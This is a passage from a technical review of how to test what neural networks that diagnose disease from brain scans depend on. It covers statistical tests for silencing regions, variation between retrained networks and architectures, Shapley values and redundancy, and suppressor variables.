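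A map of average drops in probability therefore gives little weight to the patients with the most confident predictions, who may be the most typical cases. Measuring changes in log-odds, which the investigator can read just before the final sigmoid, avoids this problem. But log-odds can change without any change in performance. A doctor would treat person C the same way at 0.98 as at 0.999. Log-odds are therefore useful for measuring how much evidence a region supplied, but loss or accuracy is better for testing whether the network's performance depended on it.

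Silencing a region sometimes improves the model's prediction. If it raises the predicted probability of disease in a patient, the prediction gets better, which means that the region had counted against the diagnosis, perhaps because it was well preserved. The same rise in a healthy person makes the prediction worse, so a map that averages changes in the probability of disease over both groups mixes improvements with losses in accuracy.

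Silencing a region can improve results across the whole test set for several reasons. The region may have supplied a pattern that held in the training scans but not in new people, or the improvement may be chance. Silencing can also cancel an unrelated bias. Suppose the scanner at a new hospital makes a brain-age network overestimate everyone's age by two years. If silencing a region lowers every estimate by two years, the error falls even though the region was useful. To test for this, the investigator can correct each network's average error, estimated in separate people, before comparing the intact and silenced networks.

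Some studies can't detect an improvement in accuracy because they analyse only people the intact network classified correctly, so accuracy starts at 100%.

### Telling an effect from chance

The network is frozen, so the drop in its accuracy on the test set is known exactly, but its accuracy might not drop for similar people outside the test set.

Take an invented test set of 60 people, each with one scan. The intact network classifies 51 correctly, and with a region silenced it classifies 45 correctly, so accuracy falls from 85% to 75%. The evidence lies in the people whose result changed. If silencing were as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to spoil a right one, each changed result would be like a coin toss. The exact version of McNemar's test uses this to calculate

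p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, g)] / 2ⁿ

where n is the number of people whose result changed, g is the smaller of the numbers lost and gained, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. (If lost and gained are equal, p is 1.)

If the model loses six correct diagnoses and gains none, p = 2/64, or 0.03. If it loses nine and gains three, p = 598/4,096, or 0.15. Accuracy drops by ten points in both cases, but only the first p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Readers can't tell the two cases apart if a paper reports only the accuracies before and after silencing.

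For log loss, the investigator can subtract each person's loss before silencing from their loss after it, then test whether the differences tend to be positive. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test does this using the ranks of the differences, so one person's extreme difference can't dominate the result. Petersen and colleagues used it to compare models trained on the same data.

The sample size in these tests should be the number of people, not the number of scans. Rieke and colleagues' 969 scans, for example, came from only 344 people. A region that matters in someone's first scan will probably matter in their second, so treating repeat scans as independent makes the p-value too small. A simple remedy is to average the results from each person's scans before running the test.

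A small p-value also doesn't rule out that the replacement value caused the damage.

### Testing a hundred regions

An investigator who silences 100 regions and tests each at the 0.05 level should expect up to five false positives, even if none of the regions matters. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 99.4%. In a long list of regions, the lead of the one with the largest effect is probably due partly to chance.

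The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 100 regions, the threshold becomes 0.0005, and the region whose silencing made six correct diagnoses wrong (p = 0.03) no longer passes. If silencing a region corrected no wrong diagnoses, it would have to make at least 12 correct ones wrong to pass, which would lower accuracy from 85% to 65%. With 100 regions, a test set of 60 people can therefore reveal only very large effects on accuracy.

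Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap, and neighbouring brain regions often have similar effects. A permutation test can take this into account:

1. Calculate the change in loss for every person and every region.
2. For each person, toss a coin, and on heads reverse the sign of that person's changes in all the regions together.
3. Average over people and record the largest regional effect.
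4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Accept a region only if its real effect exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

The test reverses the signs of all of a person's changes together, which preserves the similarity between regions. It assumes that if a region made no difference, increases and decreases of the same size would be equally likely. An investigator who can tolerate some false positives among candidate regions can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted regions.

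The count of tests should include everything the investigator tried. Silencing 100 regions with three replacement values each, and measuring the change with two scores, gives 600 results. Reporting the best of them as the best of 100 understates how easily chance could have produced it.

### Retraining the same network

Two trainings on the same data produce different networks, because training begins with random weights and takes the scans in random order. Researchers control both with a random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random values. Testing one network on more patients can't show whether another would use the same regions. As *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* points out, a single run gives one estimate from a range of unknown width. Yet of the 75 neuroimaging studies that Munroe and colleagues reviewed, 62 did not evaluate how robust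 their explanations were to any change in data, preprocessing or model.

Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019), in *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, measured how much retraining matters for Alzheimer's disease. Theirs is the experiment mentioned earlier that raised gray matter values in patients' scans, looking for the smallest increase that made the network classify the patients as healthy. A mask m gives each voxel u a value from 0 to 1, and the altered scan is

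X′(u) = m(u)·X(u) + (1 − m(u))·μ

where X(u) is the original gray matter value and μ is 1, the highest possible value. A mask value of 1 leaves the voxel alone, and 0 fills it with gray matter. With the network frozen, a program adjusts the mask to minimise

λ₁·Σ|1 − m(u)|^β₁ + λ₂·Σ|∇m(u)|^β₂ + f(X′)

The first term penalises changing many voxels. The second penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring voxels, which keeps the mask from breaking up into specks. The third, f(X′), is high when the network still classifies the altered scans as patients' scans. The constants λ₁, λ₂, β₁ and β₂ set the balance between the terms. Because the scans were aligned, the researchers could fit one mask to a group of patients as well as separate masks to single scans.

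An optimised mask can cover several distant areas at once. Its drawbacks, according to Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues' later review, are that someone has to choose the constants and that the program may find an artefact that fools the network instead of the region the network normally uses. In one photograph, a mask that should have covered a maypole created patterns in the sky.

The 2019 study compared masks in two ways. First, it added up how much each mask changed in each of 120 atlas regions and calculated the cosine similarity between the regional totals for two masks. The similarity is 1 if the changes have the same proportions across regions and 0 if the masks have no region in common. Two masks that each cover two regions equally and share one of them score 0.5. Second, it applied a mask made for one case to another case and recorded the probability that the network still gave to the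 true diagnosis. A low probability means that the mask also works in the second case.

| Masks compared | Similarity by region | Probability of the true diagnosis with the other mask |
|---|---|---|
| Scans of the same patient at different visits | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Scans of different patients | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Networks trained on different splits of the data | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Networks trained again on the same split | 0.69 | 0.82 |

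Retraining changed the masks but had little effect on performance. The five networks trained on different splits had balanced accuracies between 0.86 and 0.90 on the test set, but a mask that stopped one network from detecting the disease usually didn't stop another. Retraining on the same split changed the masks about as much as changing the split did, so randomness in how training starts and proceeds seems to matter more than which people are in the training set. The splits were fairly similar, though, because any two training sets shared three-quarters of their people.

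Despite the low similarity, the networks relied on related parts of the brain. For all five splits, the five most affected regions included at least one hippocampus and one parahippocampal gyrus, the strip of cortex beside it. The fusiform gyrus appeared in four of the five lists and the amygdala in three. The putamen, pallidum, thalamus and inferior temporal gyrus appeared in one each. Researchers who trained the network only once could have reported any of these last four as a finding.

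Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues point out that masks differed more between two trainings of the network than between two patients. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the penalties on mask size and roughness were 100 times as strong for single scans as for groups. A better comparison uses only group masks. When the team kept the same network and fitted the mask to patients from a separate Australian study, the similarity was between 0.89 and 0.99, far higher than after retraining.

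The masks may have exploited quirks of each network, which would also explain why they didn't transfer. The smoothness penalty and the plausible anatomy make this less likely, but silencing whole atlas regions in the same networks would have tested it more directly.

The researchers suggest that more training data might make the networks agree, but evidence from heart recordings is discouraging. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses on more than 870,000 electrocardiograms, with a mean AUC above 0.95 for every diagnosis. They made heatmaps with 12 methods, mostly based on gradients. For most methods, the average correlation between maps from different trainings was only 0.41 to 0.65.

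In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied the Rashomon effect, in which many different models perform about equally well on the same task. They trained pools of 100 networks in which only the starting weights varied, only the order of the data, or only dropout (randomly switching off units during training). They compared the networks using four methods, including occlusion. On tabular data, networks with different starting weights generally agreed least about which features were most important. On photographs, the three sources of randomness differed less in their effects. An investigator who repeats training should therefore change the starting weights, since reshuffling the data alone may make the results look too stable.

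Retraining can also move the borders of the regions. FastSurfer is a network that outlines brain structures on MRI. *Uncertain but Useful* (2025) reports that FastSurfer's training is at least as sensitive to tiny numerical differences as the older software it is meant to replace, and more sensitive in the cortex. Changing the random seed produced a related pattern of variation, so training with different seeds is a practical way to measure this sensitivity. If a study uses such a network's outlines to decide which voxels to silence, its results will include this variation.

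### Heatmaps from ten identical trainings

In *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, Eitel and Ritter (2019) asked which heatmap methods give similar results when training is repeated. They used the same 344 people as Rieke and colleagues and trained one network design ten times with identical settings but different random starts. Balanced accuracy averaged 86.7% and ranged from 83.1% to 90.1%.

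They compared occlusion with three methods that work backwards from the output. Gradient × input multiplies each voxel's gradient by its value. Guided backpropagation passes back only positive gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the voxels. The table gives the distance between average maps from different trainings, for correctly classified patients, and the average overlap between the ten highest-ranked atlas regions:

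| Method | Distance between maps | Top-ten overlap, regions ranked by total | Top-ten overlap, regions ranked by average per voxel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3,102 | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Guided backpropagation | 2,930 | 96.6% | 80.6% |
| LRP | 2,241 | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| Occlusion | 25,553 | 84.6% | 74.2% |

Occlusion has by far the largest distance, but the measure is biased against it. Eitel and Ritter scaled each average map by its highest value, then took the square root of the summed squared voxel differences between maps. A gradient map has sharp peaks, so most voxels are close to zero in every training run and contribute little. A large occlusion patch spreads high values over many voxels, so more of them can contribute.

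If the maps from two trainings differ by 0.1 at every highlighted voxel, the Euclidean distance between them is 1 with 100 highlighted voxels and 10 with 10,000, although the relative disagreement is the same. Eitel and Ritter suggest that occlusion's low sharpness may explain its result. A smaller patch would give a sharper map, but they judged a one-voxel patch computationally infeasible.

Occlusion was more consistent than gradient × input when the comparison used regions instead of voxels. It was also more consistent (67.8% against 46.4%) on a third ranking, which ordered regions by their total in patients divided by their total in healthy people. The ranking by total is the least informative of the three, because two networks can agree on the cerebral white matter and cerebellum simply because those regions are large.

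*Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020), a review, repeats the ranking but goes too far in treating LRP's first place as a sign of its superiority, since a method that returned the same picture of a brain for every network would score perfectly. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues make this objection in their review, arguing that if the ten networks used different regions, a faithful method should give ten different maps. They add that guided backpropagation, one of the two most consistent methods, can produce the same map for a trained network even after its weights are replaced with random ones.

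LRP's consistency doesn't show that its heatmaps are accurate either. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, tested heatmaps on about 45,000 brain scans. They trained networks to predict measurements, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus, that they had processed to depend on a single brain structure, so they knew where the relevant signal was. They confirmed this by removing the structure from the scans, which left the networks almost unable to predict the measurement. LRP repeatedly highlighted regions unrelated to the task.

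Coarser summaries tend to repeat better than individual heatmaps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares models by correlating their region scores over a whole dataset. Most of these correlations stayed highly stable when the models were retrained with new seeds, even though heatmaps are known to vary between seeds. This is a reason to report the effects of silencing by atlas region rather than by single voxel.

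### Seven architectures for schizophrenia

Changing the network's design is a harder test of agreement than changing the seed. In *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps*, Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger (2026) trained seven architectures to distinguish 101 people with schizophrenia from 91 healthy people. All had average accuracies above 70% and AUCs from 0.75 to 0.85, and their accuracies did not differ significantly.

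They compared the networks with Grad-CAM, a gradient method that doesn't silence anything. It weights each feature map in a late convolutional layer by the average gradient of the output with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps, and enlarges the result to the scan's size. Most architectures gave very different maps. Four failed the requirement that at least half of the highlighted signal lie within the brain, even though the researchers had removed the skull from the scans. One of the four was Rieke and colleagues' Alzheimer's network, adapted to the new task.

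The researchers kept two architectures, BrainID and ResNet18, and looked for the voxels where the maps of patients and healthy people differed most. No voxel was in the top 1% for both architectures. When they included all voxels that passed their statistical correction, the strongest overlap was mainly in the right frontal lobe. The right superior frontal gyrus and part of the right inferior frontal gyrus appeared in each architecture's individual results and in the overlap.

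This is good evidence that networks with similar accuracy can produce different heatmaps, but weaker evidence that they depended on different regions. Siegel and colleagues found that Grad-CAM consistently failed to locate known signals in brain scans, so some of the disagreement may come from Grad-CAM itself. The design also can't separate the effect of architecture from chance in training, because Jelitzki and colleagues made maps from only one network per architecture, the one that had scored best in cross-validation. Two trainings of the same architecture might have disagreed just as much.

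BrainID and ResNet18 were kept partly because their maps were centred in different places for patients and healthy people, which made a later test more likely to find differences between those groups. Silencing the same atlas regions in several training runs of all seven architectures would have avoided this selection and given every network's result in the same unit, such as the change in log loss.

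### Intervals over people, training runs and architectures

The evidence a report needs depends on its claim. A hospital that wants to know what its installed network depends on needs only an interval over people, because it is studying one network. A researcher who claims that training on these scans leads networks to use the hippocampus also needs an interval over training runs. To claim that networks in general rely on the hippocampus for this diagnosis, the researcher must test different architectures too.

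A bootstrap can provide an interval over people. For a test set of 60, a program draws 60 people at random, allowing repeats, and averages their silencing effects. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. For an interval over training runs, the investigator silences the region in each trained network and uses each network's average effect to calculate the interval.

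The two intervals can be very different. Suppose that in five trainings, silencing the hippocampus raises the log loss by 0.20, 0.18, 0.05, 0.22 and 0.15. The mean is 0.16, and the 95% interval over runs is 0.08 to 0.24. If the investigator had trained only the third network, a bootstrap over people might have given an interval of 0.03 to 0.07, which would be precise for that network but a poor guide to the others. Testing 60 people on five networks also does not give 300 independent results, because the same people appear five times.

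Researchers choose architectures by hand and rarely test more than a few, so the architectures aren't a random sample of all possible designs, as an interval calculated across them would imply. It is better to report each architecture's effect separately, with an interval calculated over several training runs. This also shows whether the effect varies more between architectures than between repeated trainings of one design.

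It is useful to include a simple model in the comparison. Petersen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to age, head size, and the volumes of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. On average, it detected Alzheimer's disease better than their convolutional network. Such a model has a single best set of weights for a given training set, so retraining it properly gives the same silencing effects each time.

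The main obstacle to repeating the training is computing time. Each of Petersen and colleagues' convolutional networks took about twelve hours to train on one graphics processor, so ten trainings would take five days, and ten trainings of seven architectures about five weeks. Splitting the work across several processors can shorten this. A study that trains a network only once can still report an interval that reflects variation between people, as long as it limits its conclusions to that trained network.

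## When parts back each other up or interact

Silencing parts one at a time can miss the parts a network depends on most. Suppose a network diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from the left and right hippocampus, and either is enough by itself. Its accuracy is 80% with one or both intact, and 50%, no better than guessing, with neither. Silencing either hippocampus alone therefore has no effect on accuracy, but silencing both lowers it by 30 points.

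The opposite can also happen, when a network needs two regions together and can do nothing with just one. The three invented networks below all start at 80% and fall to 50% without the two regions, but they use the regions differently:

| How the network uses the regions | Accuracy with one intact | Cost of silencing one | Cost of silencing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 80% | 0 points | 30 points |
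| Each adds its own evidence | 65% | 15 points | 30 points |
| It needs both | 50% | 30 points | 30 points |

Adding up the losses from silencing each region separately gives the right total only for the network in the middle row. The sum is zero for the top row and 60 points for the bottom row, twice as much as that network can lose.

### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value divides the total among the parts by averaging how much each one adds when all of them are silenced and then restored one by one, over every possible order. In the top row of the table, restoring the left hippocampus first raises accuracy by 30 points, and restoring the right then adds nothing. In the other order, the right adds the 30 points. Averaging over the two orders gives each hippocampus 15 points.

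With n parts there are n! possible orders, and the value of part i is

φ_i = (1/n!) · Σ_π [ v(P_i(π) ∪ {i}) − v(P_i(π)) ]

where π runs over all the orders and P_i(π) is the set of parts restored before i. The function v(S) is the model's performance with only the parts in S intact, minus its performance with everything silenced.

Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, list four properties of this formula, and cite Lloyd Shapley's proof from 1953 that no other formula has all four:

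- The values of all the parts add up to the total performance (efficiency).
- Two parts that add the same amount to every combination of the others get the same value (symmetry).
- A part that never changes the performance gets zero (null player).
- If the performance is the sum of two scores, each part's value is the sum of its values for the two scores (linearity).

They also work through an example with three players who earn 7, 11 and 14 alone, 18, 21 and 23 in pairs, and 25 together. Removing each player from the full team lowers the total by 2, 4 and 7, which adds up to only 13 of the 25. The Shapley values are 5.3, 8.3 and 11.3, which add up to 25 before rounding.

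A Shapley value does not show whether parts back each other up or need each other. Each region's value is 15 in all three rows of the table above. The interaction, v(both) − v(left) − v(right), differs between the rows. It is −30 when either region is enough, 0 when each adds its own evidence, and +30 when the network needs both.

Exact calculation is rarely possible for a whole brain, because 110 atlas regions have 2¹¹⁰ combinations, or about 10³³. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. Researchers therefore estimate the values from a random sample of orders:

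1. Put the parts in a random order.
2. Silence all of them and record the performance.
3. Restore them one at a time in that order, recording how much each one changes the performance.
4. Repeat with other random orders and average the changes for each part.

If restoring a region adds 30 points in half the orders and nothing in the rest, 100 random orders estimate its value with a standard error of 1.5 points. Using 1,000 orders reduces this to about 0.5. Rozemberczki and colleagues describe a simple way to improve the estimate by pairing each random order with its reverse, so that if two regions back each other up, each comes first equally often.

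### Age and identity from functional connectivity

In *Transfer learning improves resting-state functional connectivity pattern analysis using convolutional neural networks*, Vakli, Deák-Meszlényi and colleagues (2018) found what looks like redundancy in brain data. Their networks used the correlations between 111 brain regions to classify healthy people as young or elderly. The researchers had scanned 57 people themselves (28 young and 29 elderly) and also had 700 public scans of people in the two age groups, made on other scanners.

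Setting a single region's row and column to zero barely changed accuracy, lowering it by an average of 0.3 percentage points, or about a sixth of a person out of 57. The one clear exception was the right anterior supramarginal gyrus, part of the parietal lobe. Zeroing it lowered accuracy by about 9 points (five people) in the model trained on public scans.

Silencing a whole functional network (a set of regions whose activity tends to rise and fall together) lowered accuracy more than silencing a single region. The model trained on the in-house scans classified 48 of 57 people correctly, or 84.2%. Silencing the default mode network, which is most active when people are at rest, lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, to 41 people. If ten regions each had the average effect of a single region, their effects would add up to only about 3 points.

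A net loss of seven correct diagnoses is still weak evidence. Even if seven diagnoses went from right to wrong and none went the other way, the exact test on changed cases gives p = 0.016, which is not significant after correcting for about ten functional networks.

The functional network that mattered most also depended on the training data. A model trained only on the public scans classified 49 of the same 57 people correctly. Silencing the visuospatial network reduced this to 32, not far above guessing. When Vakli and colleagues trained a model on the public scans first and then on their own, the visuospatial network remained important, but the executive control or sensorimotor network also mattered, depending on which layers they had retrained from scratch.

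The results also depended on who was in the test set. In a second sample of 60 people, the model trained on public scans gave only five fewer correct answers when either the visuospatial network or the default mode network was silenced. The in-house result is weak evidence that ageing mainly affects the default mode network, because the model trained on the in-house scans was right for only 60.9% of the public ones. Vakli and colleagues suspect that it had learned details specific to their own scanning methods.

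*Pretraining for Large-Scale Functional Connectome Fingerprinting Supports Generalization and Transfer Learning* uses far more data. Its models take a matrix of correlations between 100 brain regions and identify which of 4,987 people it came from. The best model identified the right person for 97.6% of 13,750 test scans, which were made on different days from the training scans. It used partial correlations, which measure the relationship between two regions after removing the influence of all the others.

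Silencing a single region made very little difference to this model. Silencing each of 17 functional networks separately lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 points. The study then silenced the networks cumulatively, starting with the one that had the largest effect alone. Accuracy was 69.4% with four silenced and 40.4% with five. Silencing the top four together lowered accuracy by 28.2 points, compared with a total of 3.1 points when they were silenced separately.

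A second model, which used ordinary correlations, gave quite different results. Silencing one part of the default mode network lowered its accuracy from 93.3% to 69.1%, a drop of 24.2 points. Silencing another part alone lowered it by 18.7 points, and silencing both lowered it to 46.1%. The combined drop of 47.2 points was only slightly more than the sum of the separate drops, 42.9, so this model seems to have had little backup for either part.

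The study applied an exact test to the scans whose result changed, and even the 0.9-point drop was significant. But the 13,750 scans came from only about 2,000 people, so the p-values are too small. The cumulative test also follows only one of many possible orders, an order based on the single effects, which redundancy distorts. The 17 networks have 131,072 combinations, few enough to compute exact Shapley values if the model runs quickly.

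Some of the first model's robustness may come from its input. A partial correlation between two regions adjusts for every other region's activity, so a silenced region still influences the rest of the matrix after its own row and column are set to zero. Recalculating the matrix without that region would remove this influence.

Vakli and colleagues suggest a different cause, dropout during training, for the robustness of their own models. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, since the robust fingerprinting model was trained without it, while the fragile one was trained with half its hidden units switched off at random. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) found that penalising large weights during training clearly affected redundancy. The study used Shapley values to rank 200 hidden neurons in networks that classify handwritten digits. Removing the top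 40 reduced accuracy to chance in networks trained with the penalty, but only to 50% in those trained without it.

The two connectivity studies tested silencing only on models that predict age group or identity in healthy people, so they don't show whether networks that diagnose disease have as much redundancy.

### A neuron that seemed not to matter

A silenced part can seem unimportant for reasons other than redundancy. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) lesioned every element of a network small enough to understand completely. It had 19 neurons and 51 connections and played the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary program had designed it by keeping and altering the versions that scored best. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a typical human player.

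Fakhar and Hilgetag first silenced the elements one at a time. Silencing neuron 0 cut all 11 of its connections but hardly changed the score. Yet cutting only the connection from neuron 0 back to itself, one of those 11, did more damage than any other single lesion.

They then used multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which applies the Shapley formula to lesions of many elements at once. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues introduced the method in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004). Using 1,000 random orders, which required about 70,000 combinations of lesions, they found that neuron 0 was the most important neuron. Its connection to itself had a high positive value, and the connection to it from input neuron −4 had a negative value.

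The wiring explains these results. Neuron 0 stands for the choice to do nothing. Input −4 excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Cutting only the self-connection makes neuron 0 overactive, so the player stands still and gets shot. Cutting the input as well removes the excitation, so the player moves again and the score recovers. Silencing the whole neuron cuts both connections, which is why silencing it seemed harmless.

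Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give biased results. That is fair if the aim is to find every element that takes part in the network's working. But lesioning neuron 0 alone correctly showed that the intact network does not need it. It would be a mistake to infer from this that nothing connected to neuron 0 matters.

They also found that a second measure can seem to confirm the ranking when it shouldn't, because two measures that rely on single lesions can miss the same interaction. The single lesions that hurt the score most also tended to change the correlations between neurons most, but the Shapley values showed no such relationship.

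### When a second lesion restores function

Neurologists call this kind of recovery a paradoxical lesion effect, or the Sprague effect, after the researcher who reported it in cats in the 1960s. According to *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference*, damage to the cats' cortex disturbed their visual attention, and a second lesion in the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, reversed the problem. Human cases are rare. In one, damage to the right parietal lobe made a patient neglect the left side of space, and later damage to the left frontal lobe reversed this.

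One explanation is that the first lesion leaves another region too active or too strongly inhibited, and the second lesion restores the balance. *A frontal transcallosal inhibition loop mediates interhemispheric balance in visuospatial processing* supports this with an experiment in rodents. Disabling one side of the brain biased the animals' visual choices, and activating inhibitory cells on both sides reversed the bias. Unlike a living brain, Fakhar and Hilgetag's network couldn't rewire itself after damage, so competition between two parts is enough to produce the effect.

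The same thing could easily happen in a network that reads brain scans. Suppose it uses the size of the ventricles and the difference in volume between the two hippocampi, and that the ventricles alone would give 75% accuracy. Setting the left hippocampus to zero makes every brain look extremely lopsided, so the network classifies everyone as a patient, and accuracy falls to 50% if half the people are healthy. Setting both hippocampi to zero makes the difference zero for everyone, so the network relies on the ventricles and accuracy rises to 75%.

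Someone who silenced only the left hippocampus would overestimate how much the network needs it. An easy check is to silence matching regions on both sides together, as well as each side separately.

### The price of silencing many parts

The most obvious drawback of Shapley values is computing time. At a tenth of a second per scan, silencing 110 regions one at a time in 60 people takes 11 minutes, while estimating Shapley values from 1,000 orders takes about seven and a half days. Using larger parts reduces the time. Dixit and colleagues analysed a language model with 56 billion parameters by treating it as 256 large components. Removing the 70 that contributed least to arithmetic lowered the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by only 14 percentage points, from about 65%. Removing just one of the top contributors lowered it by a similar amount.

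A more serious problem for brain scans is that most of the altered inputs are far out of distribution. A region is equally likely to come at any position in a random order, so about half of its measured contributions come from scans in which at least half of the other regions are silenced. Such unusual inputs may also partly explain the sharp fall after the fourth and fifth functional networks in the fingerprinting study.

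Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, question why a feature's behavior should matter in models that lack most of their inputs and predict badly. They compare Shapley values with a simpler method that leaves out one feature, refits the model and measures the increase in error, and conclude that Shapley values take much more computation and add little. They also object to the efficiency property because they see no clear reason for importance to add up when features interact. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) goes further, arguing that dividing up a game's winnings does not match what people want from an explanation.

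The importance of correlated features is especially hard to judge. In one of Verdinelli and Wasserman's examples, an outcome depends on one feature, and all the others are exact copies of it. Leaving that feature out does not worsen the prediction, because a copy can replace it. Its Shapley value is an equal share of the total, so with 100 identical features it gets only 1% and still looks unimportant. In another example, the outcome does not depend on a feature, but the feature gets a share of the credit because it is a copy of features that do matter.

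The undeserved credit arises because Verdinelli and Wasserman's formula uses the best possible model for each set of features. If a frozen network doesn't use the amygdala, replacing the amygdala with any fixed value leaves the output unchanged, so the amygdala's Shapley value is zero. It gets credit only if the investigator retrains the network for each combination of regions, or fills in silenced regions with values predicted from the intact ones.

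### Silencing groups chosen in advance

An investigator can avoid much of this work by silencing a few groups of regions instead of thousands of combinations. Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2023), in *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping*, argue that groups are the practical unit when inputs are highly correlated. The groups can come from prior knowledge, such as anatomy, or from a program that clusters similar inputs. For example, an investigator can test whether a diagnosis depends on the medial temporal lobe by silencing all of its regions on both sides, which takes one extra run through the test set.

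*Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction* (Paillard, Collas and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of brain regions on Alzheimer's data. The data contained average gray matter values for 116 regions in 1,616 people, and correlations between regions ranged from 0.32 to 0.94. The model was a support vector classifier, which is simpler than a neural network. A program joined the most similar regions into pairs, then into larger groups, until one group contained the whole brain. This produced 231 groups, counting the single regions.

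Silencing a group meant replacing its values with ones that were plausible given the rest of that person's brain. This keeps the altered data realistic, but it removes only the information that the other regions can't supply. In a simple linear model with two inputs, the measured importance of each is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is their correlation. The left and right caudate nuclei, deep structures involved in movement and learning, had a correlation of 0.84, which would leave each with 29% of its importance in such a model. In the classifier that separated Alzheimer's disease from mild cognitive impairment, the two caudates were significant as a pair but not individually.

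Paillard and colleagues compared their method with SAGE, which is based on Shapley values. SAGE marked every region their method had found and many more, and they think many of the extra regions were merely correlated with useful ones. The difference was clearer in EEG recordings from 1,234 people with their eyes open or closed. Closing the eyes is known to strengthen waves of about 10 cycles per second at the back of the head, but SAGE spread the credit over a wide range of frequencies and electrodes.

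Their own method at first found nothing there, because all 442 measurements had correlations above 0.9. They then passed each group's importance down to its members, which picked out the expected frequency and location. The 55 measurements it selected recovered 96% of the full model's performance. No one has yet proved that this extra step controls false positives.

Silencing regions in groups can miss redundancy, because the backup may lie outside the group. If a network can use either the hippocampi or the amygdalae, silencing both hippocampi will have little effect. An investigator who suspects this can silence every pair of regions. With 110 regions there are 5,995 pairs, which would take about ten hours at the same speed as before. So many tests also call for a strict statistical correction. Testing pairs would still miss redundancy among three regions that can each substitute for the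 other two.

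## Why a model can depend on something that is not the disease

If silencing a region makes a network's diagnoses much worse, the result repeats in new patients and retrained networks, and the replacement value didn't cause it, then the network depends on that region. Even so, the disease may not have affected the region, because a network can gain accuracy from anything that helps it sort its training scans.

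### An input that only cancels noise

An input can improve a diagnosis without having any link to it. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use an example with two inputs:

x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

The disease signal z is +1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, and η is noise. Input 1 could be the brightness of a damaged region, and input 2 the brightness of healthy tissue that shares the same scanner noise. The model subtracts the second from the first, which leaves exactly z, so every diagnosis is correct. If η follows a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1) and half the people are patients, silencing has these effects:

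| What the model receives | Output | Accuracy | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs | z | 100% | 0 |
| Input 2 set to its average, 0 | z + η | 84% | 1 |
| Input 2 taken from another person | z + η − η′ | 76% | 2 |
| Input 1 set to its average, 0 | −η | 50% | 2 |

With input 2 silenced, a patient's output is 1 + η, which is negative only when η is below −1, or 16% of the time. Yet input 2 has the same distribution in patients and healthy people, so a model with only this input could do no better than guess. Retraining without input 2 doesn't help either, because the best possible model without it also reaches only 84%.

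Wilming and colleagues derived the effect for the general case, in which the two inputs share only part of their noise. Setting input 2 to zero raises the squared error by α²c²s₁², where α is the weight on input 1, c is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs, and s₁ is the standard deviation of the noise in input 1. Permuting input 2 raises the error by twice as much. In the example, α, c and s₁ all equal 1, which gives the errors of 1 and 2 in the table. The effect disappears only if the inputs share no noise, which is unlikely for neighbouring regions of one scan.

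Suppressors can also be ordinary patient characteristics. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model diagnoses the disease better if it adjusts for age. A brain-scan network might similarly use head size to judge whether a hippocampus is small for that person. Silencing the skull would then make its diagnoses less accurate, although Alzheimer's disease doesn't alter the skull.

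Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) make the general argument in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A forward model describes how a brain process produces the measurements, and a backward model recovers the process from the measurements. Classifiers are backward models. They have to remove noise to recover a signal, so their weights depend on the noise as well as the signal. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

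In one of their examples, two groups differ in channel 1 but not in channel 2, yet the best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Silencing does somewhat better than reading the weights here, because it ranks channel 1 first. With the means and variances they give, silencing channel 1 would lower accuracy from 99% to 50%, and silencing channel 2 would lower it to 93%. But that smaller drop still makes channel 2 look as though it carries some of the signal.

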